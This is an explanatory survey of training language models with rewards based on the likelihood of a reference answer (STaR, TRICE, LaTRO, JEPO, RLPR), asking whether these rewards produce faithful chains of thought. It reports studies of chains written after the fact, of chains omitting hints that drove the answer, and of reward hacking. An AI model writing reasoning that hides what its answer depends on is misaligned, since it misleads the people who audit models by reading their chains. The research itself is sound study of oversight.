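# Rewarding reasoning by how likely it makes the reference answer: does it produce faithful chains of thought?

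## The reward, and what counts as faithful reasoning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Given the question 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" and then answer 408. Every later token can depend on the chain, so the model can add the 340 and 68 it has already written instead of computing the whole product at once.

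Chains of thought often make a model's answers more accurate, and people can read them, which in principle lets a developer or an auditor see how the model got to its answer. This only works if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the answer actually depends on. Since 2025, several groups have trained models by rewarding a chain according to the probability the model then gives to a known correct answer. That reward plainly encourages accuracy, but it is much less obvious whether it also encourages faithfulness.

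### Sampling chains and scoring them

Ordinary text seldom contains worked reasoning for a model to imitate. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the field relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model samples several chains of thought for each question (eight in *RLPR*, by Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), and a reward function scores each one. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that question, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-than-average chains more likely and the others less likely.

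The quantity that drives the adjustment goes by the name of advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) gives its simplest form. If the model samples $G$ chains for one question and chain $i$ earns reward $r_i$, then

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Either way, a positive advantage means only that a chain received a higher reward than the average of the chains sampled with it.

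Most reasoning models have been trained with an outcome reward. The model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and a checker gives 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The alternative is process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute many problems to outcome rewards, because the algorithm can't tell from a single number at the end which step deserved the credit.

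### Reading the reward off the reference answer

An outcome reward needs a checker. Arithmetic and code have one; a long proof or a free-form explanation usually does not. But the training data often does contain a reference answer, written $a^*$, and this is enough for a likelihood reward. The procedure is to take the question $q$ and the sampled chain $z$, paste the reference answer after them, and read off the probability that a model gives to that answer. The log-probability reward is

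$$R(z) = \log p(a^* \mid q, z) = \sum_{t} \log p(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t}),$$

a sum with one term for each token of the reference answer.

This reward takes little computation. A model writing an answer needs one pass through the network per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. When it scores an existing answer, all the tokens are already available, so a transformer (the network design behind most language models) can compute all their probabilities in a single pass. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't require sampling an answer. The model that assigns the probability, called the scorer, may be the model in training, a frozen copy of it, or another model.

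Leaving out the logarithm gives the probability reward, $p(a^* \mid q, z)$. This equals the average outcome reward the model would get if it sampled many answers after that chain and a checker accepted only exact matches. The log and plain probability rewards diverge when probabilities are tiny, as they are for long answers.

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the model gives 408 a probability of 0.05 when it has to answer at once, and 0.95 after the chain above. The log-probabilities are −3.00 and −0.05, so the chain raises the log-probability by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19$, or about 2.94 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A chain with an error, say 17 × 4 = 58, might raise the probability of 408 only to 0.20, a gain of 1.39 nats.

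Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to ordinary text in *RLP*, treating the next token as the reference answer. They prove that the expected gain equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts its data. So the reward is a good measure of how much the reasoning helps the model predict.

### Useful, plausible, faithful

A chain of thought is useful if it raises the probability of the correct answer. Usefulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and faithfulness, which are also easy to confuse with each other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns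 from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its comments will tend to sound right regardless of how the other model made those decisions. A faithful chain can also fail to be useful. If it accurately records the bad arithmetic that led a model to 398, it is faithful but makes the correct answer less likely.

Whether a chain "reflects the true reasoning process" is hard to test directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) splits this into three requirements based on how information reaches the answer. Information can go from the question through the chain to the answer, or straight from the question to the answer. Here $a$ is the model's own answer, which may differ from the reference answer.

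A chain is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer. Formally, the entropy $H(a \mid z)$ is low, meaning that someone who has read only the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer.

A chain of thought is complete if, once the chain is known, the question adds almost no information about the model's answer. Formally, $I(q; a \mid z) \approx 0$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the question $q$ and the answer $a$ given the chain $z$. Completeness fails if something in the question affects the answer but isn't reflected in the chain.

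Necessity means that the model uses the chain, so altering the chain alters the answer. Reading transcripts cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what would happen if the chain were changed.

For the question 7 × 8, the chain "7 × 10 = 70, 7 × 2 = 14, 70 − 14 = 56" is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can give the answer. But if the model has memorized 7 × 8, it still answers 56 when 14 is changed to 24 and 56 to 46 in the chain. The original chain is then correct and readable but not necessary, because the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

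A chain can also be necessary without being complete. If a model writes only "17 × 20 = 340" and then answers 408, changing 340 to 350 may well push the answer to 418, so the chain is necessary. But it is incomplete, because the remaining 17 × 4 came straight from the question. Completeness can also hold trivially. If a model answers "B" to everything, knowing the question never helps predict the answer, with or without a chain. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithful chain needs all three.

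### What the formula can reward

The scorer that computes the likelihood reward is given both the question and the chain, so the reward measures neither sufficiency nor completeness. To measure sufficiency, one would have to hide the question from the scorer, and to measure completeness, compare its predictions with and without the question.

The case for the reward is stronger on necessity. Sampling several chains for one question is a rough way of altering the chain. If the scorer's probability for the reference answer didn't depend on the chain, every chain would earn the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing about how to reason. So the model learns from the reward only when that probability does depend on the chain. This is probably the best reason to expect some faithfulness from the reward.

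This is worth less than it seems, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyzes groups of two and finds that only the order of the rewards affects the update. Two chains for 7 × 8 that give the answer probabilities of 0.995 and 0.994 then produce as strong an update as two chains for 17 × 24 that give it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Yu and colleagues' RLPR drops questions whose rewards vary too little, which should remove many such cases, though they do this to stabilize training rather than to improve faithfulness.

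The bigger gap is that scoring a finished chain doesn't show how the model produced it. The model's answer may have been fixed before it wrote the first word of the chain. The chain would then be a justification after the fact, but it would earn just as high a reward.

There is good evidence that this happens. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on four tasks with two possible answers. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations) on the last token before the chain. On most tasks the probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception was logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where chains improved accuracy most. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's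 direction, the answers often flipped and the chains changed with them. Some chains then contained invented facts, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, while others kept true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found similar results for reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. Probes could predict the decision before the chain began, and steering it changed behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark.

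Larger models show the pattern especially on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a chain of thought, it compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well another language model could infer it from the text so far. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark that leans on recall, the probe did far better. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. The paper's mismatch index, which is zero when both improve at the same rate, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, 0.435 against 0.227, so harder questions reduce the mismatch but don't reliably remove it.

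When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. When they instead substituted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the answer changed far more often, and on one task (spotting anachronisms) it changed more than half the time for every model. So a model can reach its answer without a chain and still change it when given a wrong one. The likelihood reward measures how a given chain affects the scorer, and a strong effect is compatible with an answer that was fixed in advance.

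### Why subtracting the no-chain score changes nothing

A natural way to avoid rewarding an idle chain is to reward only the gain in the answer's log-probability over answering at once. If the model gives 56 a probability of 0.99 without the chain and 0.995 with it, the gain for 7 × 8 is 0.005 nats, compared with 2.94 for 17 × 24. The gain works as a measure of how much the chain helps, but this change to the reward usually has no effect on training.

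The reason is one line of algebra. Let $b = \log p(a^* \mid q)$ be the no-chain score. It depends on the question and the reference answer, and every chain for that question has the same $b$. Subtract it from each reward, then compare with the group average:

$$(r_i - b) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - b) = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j .$$

The $b$ drops out. Here is the same thing with numbers, for four chains on 17 × 24 and a no-chain probability of 0.05:

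| Probability of 408 after the chain | Log-probability | Advantage | Gain over no chain | Advantage from the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1.24 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.78 | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.32 | 1.39 | −0.32 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.70 | 0.00 | −1.70 |

Dividing by the standard deviation does not bring the term back, because shifting every reward by the same amount does not change their spread. Comparing each chain with the average of the other chains, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues do, does not bring it back either. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that differences between questions cancel within the group in GRPO.

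In RLP, for example, Hatamizadeh and colleagues define the reward as the gain over a no-chain baseline, which they take from a slowly updated copy of the model. They say the copy must lag behind to discourage reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the designers wanted). But their algorithm then subtracts the group average, and the baseline is the same for every chain in the group, so by their equations it cancels out and has no effect on the update, however quickly the copy changes. The baseline is still useful for measuring whether thinking helps.

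Group comparison therefore always favors some chains, even if every chain lowers the probability of the reference answer. If the probability of 408 without a chain were 0.97, all four chains in the table would have lowered it, but training would still make the first two more likely.

The baseline does matter when training clips or thresholds rewards, or compares them across questions. RLPR subtracts the no-chain score from a probability reward and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With a no-chain probability of 0.60, the four probabilities in the table give differences of 0.35, 0, −0.40 and −0.55, which become 0.35, 0, 0 and 0 after clipping. The second chain was above the group average before clipping and is below it afterwards, and the three weaker chains now get the same reward. A threshold, such as requiring a chain to gain at least half a nat to earn anything, has a similar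 effect. When rewards from different questions are compared, subtracting the baseline helps keep easy questions, where every chain scores high, from crowding out hard ones. Subtracting the group average also wouldn't cancel a comparison term that differs from chain to chain, such as the score after a damaged copy of the same chain.

### Testing a chain by altering it

Neither the reward nor its usual baseline establishes faithfulness, so researchers have to test for it separately. One family of tests measures whether the chain is necessary by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. The four standard versions come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They are still in use; *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four to compare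 languages with much and with little training data.

Early answering cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer. If that answer already matches the final one, the rest of the chain had little effect on it. Adding mistakes replaces one sentence with a corrupted version, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the final answer changes. The other two tests check whether the chain helps in ways that its meaning doesn't show. The filler token test replaces the whole chain with dots to see whether extra computing time alone improves answers. Paraphrasing rewords the chain to see whether the choice of words carried hidden information.

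The results varied widely by task. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing barely reduced it, which is evidence against hidden computation and hidden codes, at least in that model. How much answers depended on the chain was only loosely related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, the chain improved accuracy by about one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than on any other task except AQuA. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, presumably because the larger model could answer more questions without the chain.

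The main weakness of these tests, as Lanham and colleagues state, is that nobody has an independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the results against. Cox and colleagues also raise the case of a capable model that notices a planted error in the chain and gives the right answer anyway. The test marks its reasoning as unfaithful, although the model has arguably behaved well.

### Testing a chain by planting a hint

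The other family of tests looks for influences that the chain leaves out. Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the chains. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the current form of this hint test. The model first answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint toward a particular wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors it. The test counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. In those cases, a judge, now usually another language model, decides whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

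The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as Young reports them. Across six kinds of hint, chains of thought mentioned the hint that had influenced the answer 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Training with outcome rewards made chains modestly more faithful before the gains leveled off. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of its chains mentioned them.

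These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. Young repeated it on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated version of the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. For hints that appeal to an expert's opinion, one of Young's two classifiers found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases and the other in 97.3%. The first checked whether the chain relied on the hint, while the second accepted any chain that matched certain phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. A hint test can therefore rank models under one fixed protocol, but a figure like "25% faithful"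 means little unless the hints and the judge are also reported.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to inferring that a chain is unfaithful because it omits a hint. A chain compresses a vast distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the hint may have shaped the reasoning that the chain does contain. They ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so some of the answers depended on the chain.

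Their most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect into direct and indirect effects. They measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question, keeping the chain that the model wrote without it, and recording how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question but using the chain that the model wrote with it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though none of these chains mentioned the professor. With a hint that revealed the answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect.

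They also sampled many chains per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, this rate reached almost 90% within 16 attempts under the professor hint, which they take as a sign of incomplete reporting. Under the other two hints, it barely rose in any of the small models. This evidence is weaker because their automatic judge had a precision of 36%, meaning that roughly two in three of the mentions it reported were wrong, and each additional attempt gave it another chance to report one. The mediation results are more reliable because they use measured probabilities, although the judge helped select the chains.

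In Jia and colleagues' terms, an indirect effect is evidence of necessity and a direct effect is evidence against completeness. Zaman and Srivastava often found both in the same model on the same task. Their objection therefore holds against anyone who concludes from a failed hint test that the chain played no part in producing the answer. It is less useful to an auditor who reads the chain to learn about the professor's hint and finds no mention of it. The likelihood reward doesn't encourage the model to mention the hint either, because a chain that is influenced by the hint without naming it gets the same reward as one that names it, provided the scorer assigns the reference answer the same likelihood after both.

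## JEPO and its forerunners: reasoning as a hidden variable

The likelihood reward comes from a standard idea in statistics. When something unobserved lies between what goes in and what comes out, a statistician treats it as a hidden variable (or latent variable) and averages over the values it might have taken. Here the hidden variable is the chain of thought. The probability that a model reaches the reference answer is then

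$$p(a^* \mid q) = \sum_z p(z \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, z),$$

where each chain $z$ counts in proportion to how often the model would write it. The sum runs over every text the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it exactly. The methods in this section differ mainly in what they compute instead.

### From STaR to LaTRO

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest substitute. The model writes a chain and an answer for each question, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the chains that led to the right answer. Then they repeat the process with the improved model. This roughly maximizes the chance of a correct answer, so it is close to training with an outcome reward. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reached 68.8% accuracy on CommonsenseQA (everyday-knowledge questions with five options) with this method, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer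 directly.

Questions that the model always gets wrong contribute nothing to this loop, so STaR adds a step for them called rationalization. It shows the model the correct answer, asks for a chain that leads to it, and then deletes the answer from the prompt, so the training example looks as if the model had reasoned unaided. In the notation above, this is an attempt to sample from the posterior $p(z \mid q, a^*)$, the distribution of chains given both the question and the answer. Rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%. It made little difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems (10.1% without it and 10.7% with it).

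Selecting chains by their answers lets bad reasoning through. A guess on a five-option question, for example, is right a fifth of the time. In one example from STaR's appendix, the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model's chain states that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes with the correct answer, "tree". In runs with some hinted examples in the training data, one chain gave reasons for "airport" but ended with the hinted answer, "train station". Zelikman and colleagues also raised the possibility that a model might pick its answer immediately and then write a justification for it. Later probes by Cox and colleagues suggested that this happens.

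Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) took the formula more literally in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. Their method, TRICE, tries to maximize $\log p(a^* \mid q)$, averaging over possible chains of thought. The logarithm matters because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, maximizing the plain probability gives that question a hundredth of the weight it would get under the logarithm. The researchers argue that this lower weight is why STaR tends to stop learning from hard questions.

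TRICE treats the answer as whatever the last line of the chain states, and under that assumption the gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(a^* \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid q, a^*)}\big[\nabla \log p(z \mid q)\big].$$

The goal is to sample chains from the posterior, the distribution of chains given the question and its correct answer, and make them more likely. TRICE approximates this by storing one correct chain per question. Each time the question comes up, it samples a new chain and replaces the stored one if the new one is also correct. The researchers tuned a learned prompt for Google's PaLM 2-M without changing the model's weights. TRICE reached 74.7% accuracy on GSM8K, against 53.5% for STaR, and found a correct chain for 98.8% of the training questions, against 80.2% for STaR. A simpler method that samples four new chains each time and keeps the correct ones did slightly better than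 TRICE on GSM8K, at 77.9%, but worse across the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (64.6%, against 72.8% for TRICE).

Because the answer is part of the chain, a TRICE chain is always sufficient in the formal sense, however poor the steps before the last line are. This sufficiency can mean little, as a variant that Phan and colleagues tried and rejected shows. They trained a second model, the guide, to write chains with the correct answer in view. In some runs, both models' chains shrank until they were empty. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide imitated the ordinary model's chain almost to the end and pasted in the correct answer, whether or not it followed, instead of working backwards from it. In one run, the average KL divergence between the two models (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) was 0.61 nats for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final-answer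 part. TRICE itself doesn't train a guide, but the researchers did not formally evaluate the quality of its reasoning.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trained a model to sample reasoning chains from the posterior, then fine-tuned the language model on them.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) moved from questions and answers to ordinary text. After every token of a web page, the model writes several short thoughts. The reward for each thought is the log-probability of the next few real tokens, minus the average over the thoughts at that position. This is already a log-probability reward with a group baseline, and the method adds ordinary next-token training. After this training on mathematical web pages, Mistral 7B improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark.

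The thoughts barely helped with the average token and helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. Some of the most useful thoughts nearly continued the text. In one example, the text called part of a proof "trickiest for students", and the thought just before it contained the words "to be the more difficult". A thought like this raises the target's likelihood by nearly writing it out, which is hard to call reasoning. The paper's ethics statement says it is impossible to know whether the model's written reasoning accurately represents its internal processing.

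Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, applied the log-probability reward to question answering. Their method, LaTRO, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid q)}\big[\log p(a^* \mid q, z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid q)\,\|\,p_0(z \mid q)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. The researchers sampled 16 chains per question. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B, from 72.9% to 87.6% for Phi-3.5 and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, reached only 57.2%, 75.8% and 73.2%, even though it used worked solutions that LaTRO never saw. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LaTRO gained about one percentage point on average. All the trained models look somewhat better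 than they should, because the researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its accuracy on the test set.

### The lower bound behind JEPO

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, wanted a method for answers that no simple program can check, such as proofs. They called it JEPO, for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization. Like TRICE, it starts from $\log p(a^* \mid q)$. The difficulty is that sampling a few chains gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but not of the logarithm of an average. Jensen's inequality gets around this. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

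$$\log p(a^* \mid q) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(a^* \mid q, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(a^* \mid q, z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected log-probability reward, which the researchers can estimate from a single chain. Increasing it raises a lower bound on the quantity they care about.

The lower bound can be far below the true log-probability of the reference answer. Suppose a model writes two chains equally often, and they give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability is 0.4505, and its logarithm is about −0.80. The bound is the average of the two logarithms, −0.11 and −6.91, which is about −3.51. The bad chain pulls the bound down this far even though the model reaches the right answer almost half the time.

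The gap between the two quantities, 2.71 nats here, is exactly the KL divergence from the chains the model writes to the posterior, $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid q)\,\|\,p(z \mid q, a^*)\big)$. It is zero only when the model writes chains with the same frequencies given the question alone as it would given the reference answer too. Equivalently, every chain it writes must give the reference answer the same probability.

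To tighten the bound, JEPO samples $n$ chains and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a^* \mid q, z_i)\right].$$

With $n = 1$, this is the bound above. As $n$ grows, it never falls, and it approaches $\log p(a^* \mid q)$. In the example, it rises from −3.51 with one chain to −2.15 with two and −1.21 with four. Tang and colleagues used four chains in most of their experiments.

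Averaging the probabilities before taking the log also reduces the penalty for a bad chain. JEPO credits each chain with the log of the group's average probability, minus the same quantity computed without that chain. In a group of the two chains above, the good one gets +6.11 and the bad one −0.69. Under the plain log-probability reward, with each chain compared against the other, they would get +6.80 and −6.80. In a group of four, one useless chain can lose at most $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29 nats, before JEPO rescales and clips these values. JEPO's tighter bound therefore mostly rewards a model for finding a good chain among several, while the looser bound used by the plain reward penalizes each failure severely.

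### One term for the chain, one for the answer

The model's weights affect the single-chain bound in two ways, because they determine which chains the model writes and also how likely the answer is after each of them. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla \sum_z p(z \mid q) \log p(a^* \mid q,z) = \sum_z \log p(a^* \mid q,z)\, \nabla p(z \mid q) + \sum_z p(z \mid q)\, \nabla \log p(a^* \mid q,z).$$

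Substituting $\nabla p(z \mid q) = p(z \mid q)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid q)$ turns both sums into averages over chains that the model can sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\underbrace{\log p(a^* \mid q,z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid q)}_{\text{reinforces the chain}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log p(a^* \mid q,z)}_{\text{trains the answer}}\Big].$$

The first term is reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. Subtracting the average score of the other chains reduces the noise without changing the expected update. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the sampled chain in the context. This term exists only when the model being trained is also the scorer, because training cannot change the probability that a frozen scorer assigns to the answer after a given chain.

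LaTRO has the same two terms, plus its penalty. JEPO adds the bound from several samples and an adjustable weight on the second term. Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked for short answers, while long answers needed a weight of about 1. They also penalized the model for omitting the phrase that introduces its final answer. They did not divide the log-probability by the answer's length, because JEPO worked poorly on proofs when they did.

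### JEPO on answers that a program can and cannot check

All the experiments used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The first used MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, split into 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The baseline was reinforcement learning with an outcome reward from Sympy, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Sympy also graded the test, which favors the baseline. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the baseline earned more reward on the training questions, but JEPO with several samples matched it on the test questions. The single-sample version did less well. With the larger model, JEPO reached about 70% test accuracy, modestly ahead of the baseline. So on questions with short answers, a model can learn about as much from the likelihood of the reference answer as from a checker.

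The second dataset consisted of about 22,000 examples from Numina, a large collection of mathematical problems. Sympy could not check at least 40% of the answers. On Sympy's score, the 70-billion-parameter model improved somewhat faster with the outcome reward than with JEPO. The researchers then added a second judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that voted five times on each answer Sympy had rejected. On this combined score, JEPO improved faster and finished slightly higher, especially on the uncheckable questions. JEPO's advantage on those questions therefore depends on a judge from the same family as the model it was grading, although neither method trained on that judge's verdicts. The outcome reward also improved accuracy on the uncheckable questions, so some of what the model learned from checkable answers carried over. A hybrid that used JEPO only when none of the sampled answers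 satisfied Sympy did well on both scores.

JEPO and the hybrid made the reference answers in the test set more likely, but the outcome reward did not, even as accuracy rose. Tang and colleagues explain that Sympy accepts many ways of writing the same answer, so a model can solve more problems without favoring the form used in the dataset.

For the third experiment, the researchers extracted 58,088 proofs from Numina. They had no checker for the proofs, so their baseline was supervised fine-tuning on them, with no chain of thought. After the same number of passes through the data, JEPO gave the test set's reference proofs a higher likelihood than the baseline did at both model sizes, and this likelihood also leveled off at a higher value. When the researchers reduced the weight on the supervised term to 0.01 or removed it, the 70-billion-parameter model made much less progress. Their explanation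 is that the chain for a proof tends to be a high-level outline, so the model still has to learn how to turn it into a full proof.

This is weaker evidence than the MATH result. Tang and colleagues did not sample and grade any proofs, so they showed that the reference proofs became more likely, but not that the model could write correct ones. It is also unclear how much the content of the chains contributed. JEPO trains on each proof after several different chains, and they note that this adds diversity to the training, which could reduce overfitting even if the chains contained nothing useful. Training with chains taken from other questions would have separated the effect of the content from that of the diversity. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues later compared JEPO with simpler likelihood rewards, they found that on long answers, log-probability rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning,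 and the chains were very short.

### What the theory implies about faithfulness

None of this shows that a JEPO chain is faithful. The formulas give two reasons to doubt it, though neither is based on measurements.

One concerns the posterior, which is the ideal that the bound measures chains against. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z \mid q, a^*) = \frac{p(z \mid q)\; p(a^* \mid q, z)}{p(a^* \mid q)},$$

so a chain does well if the model tends to write it anyway and if the reference answer is likely after it. Whether the steps are valid doesn't appear anywhere. Here is an invented example for 17 × 24:

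| Chain | How often the model writes it | Probability of 408 after it | Share under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| "It is 408", with no working | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Working with an error | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The posterior removes most of the chains with an error, but it doesn't favor correct working over the bare assertion. The bare assertion was one sixth as common as correct working before, and its relative frequency is slightly higher afterwards. A weak penalty for drifting increases it further. If the scorer stays fixed, LaTRO's objective is highest when each chain's frequency is proportional to $p_0(z \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, z)^{1/\beta}$. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which raises $p(a^* \mid q, z)$ to the 20th power. In the example, this probability is 0.99 for the bare assertion and 0.95 for correct working,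 and that small difference would then make the bare assertion more than a third as common as correct working.

This worry is greatest for questions that the model can already answer without writing down the steps. In JEPO and LaTRO, the model writes its chain without seeing the reference answer. If it can't work out 17 × 24 without written steps, most of its bare assertions will name the wrong number and score badly, so the reward will favor real working. STaR's rationalization lacks this protection because the model sees the answer while it writes. The guide that Phan and colleagues rejected lacked it too.

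The other reason for doubt is the supervised term, which raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model wrote. If a chain for 7 × 8 ends in 58, this term still trains the model to answer 56. With enough such updates, the model could learn to give the memorized answer regardless of the chain. The training signal from the first term would then fade, because all chains would earn the same score.

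The single-sample bound encourages this. The model from before, whose two chains give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, reaches the reference answer as often as a model that ignores its chain and always gives the answer a probability of 0.4505. But the model that ignores its chain scores far better, at −0.80 compared with −3.51. A model could also close the gap by writing good chains every time, which is what the designers want, but the bound does not distinguish this from ignoring the chain. With four samples, the difference between the two models' scores shrinks from 2.71 to 0.41 nats.

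Chen and colleagues view the supervised term more favorably, as teaching the model to use its reasoning. That is plausible when most chains are good, because the model trains on many examples of a correct answer following from the text before it. JEPO's tighter bound also helps, because its supervised term weights each chain by its share of the group's total probability for the reference answer. If two chains give that answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, about 99.9% of the weight falls on the good chain. The model therefore gets little training in giving the right answer after bad reasoning, at least until it has memorized the answer and the weights even out.

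On MATH, Tang and colleagues found that a large weight on the supervised term led to more overfitting. They speculate that the model was memorizing reference answers regardless of the quality of the chain. Ordinary overfitting, with the model still relying on its chains, could look the same in the accuracy curves. Telling the two apart would require altering the chains and checking whether the answers changed, and the researchers report no such test.

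## VeriFree and RLPR: a probability in place of an answer checker

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from mid-2025, reward the reference answer's probability directly, whereas JEPO and LaTRO build on its logarithm. Both newer methods were designed to let models practice reasoning in subjects where nobody can write a reliable answer checker.

### The trouble with answer checkers

A rule-based checker extracts text from the model's response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. As *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out, each step can go wrong, and a checker that rejects a correct answer penalizes the model for doing what it should.

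The problem is worse outside mathematics and code, where answers are often phrases or sentences. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A typical rule-based checker accepts "No" but rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic", so a correct answer gets the same reward as a wrong one.

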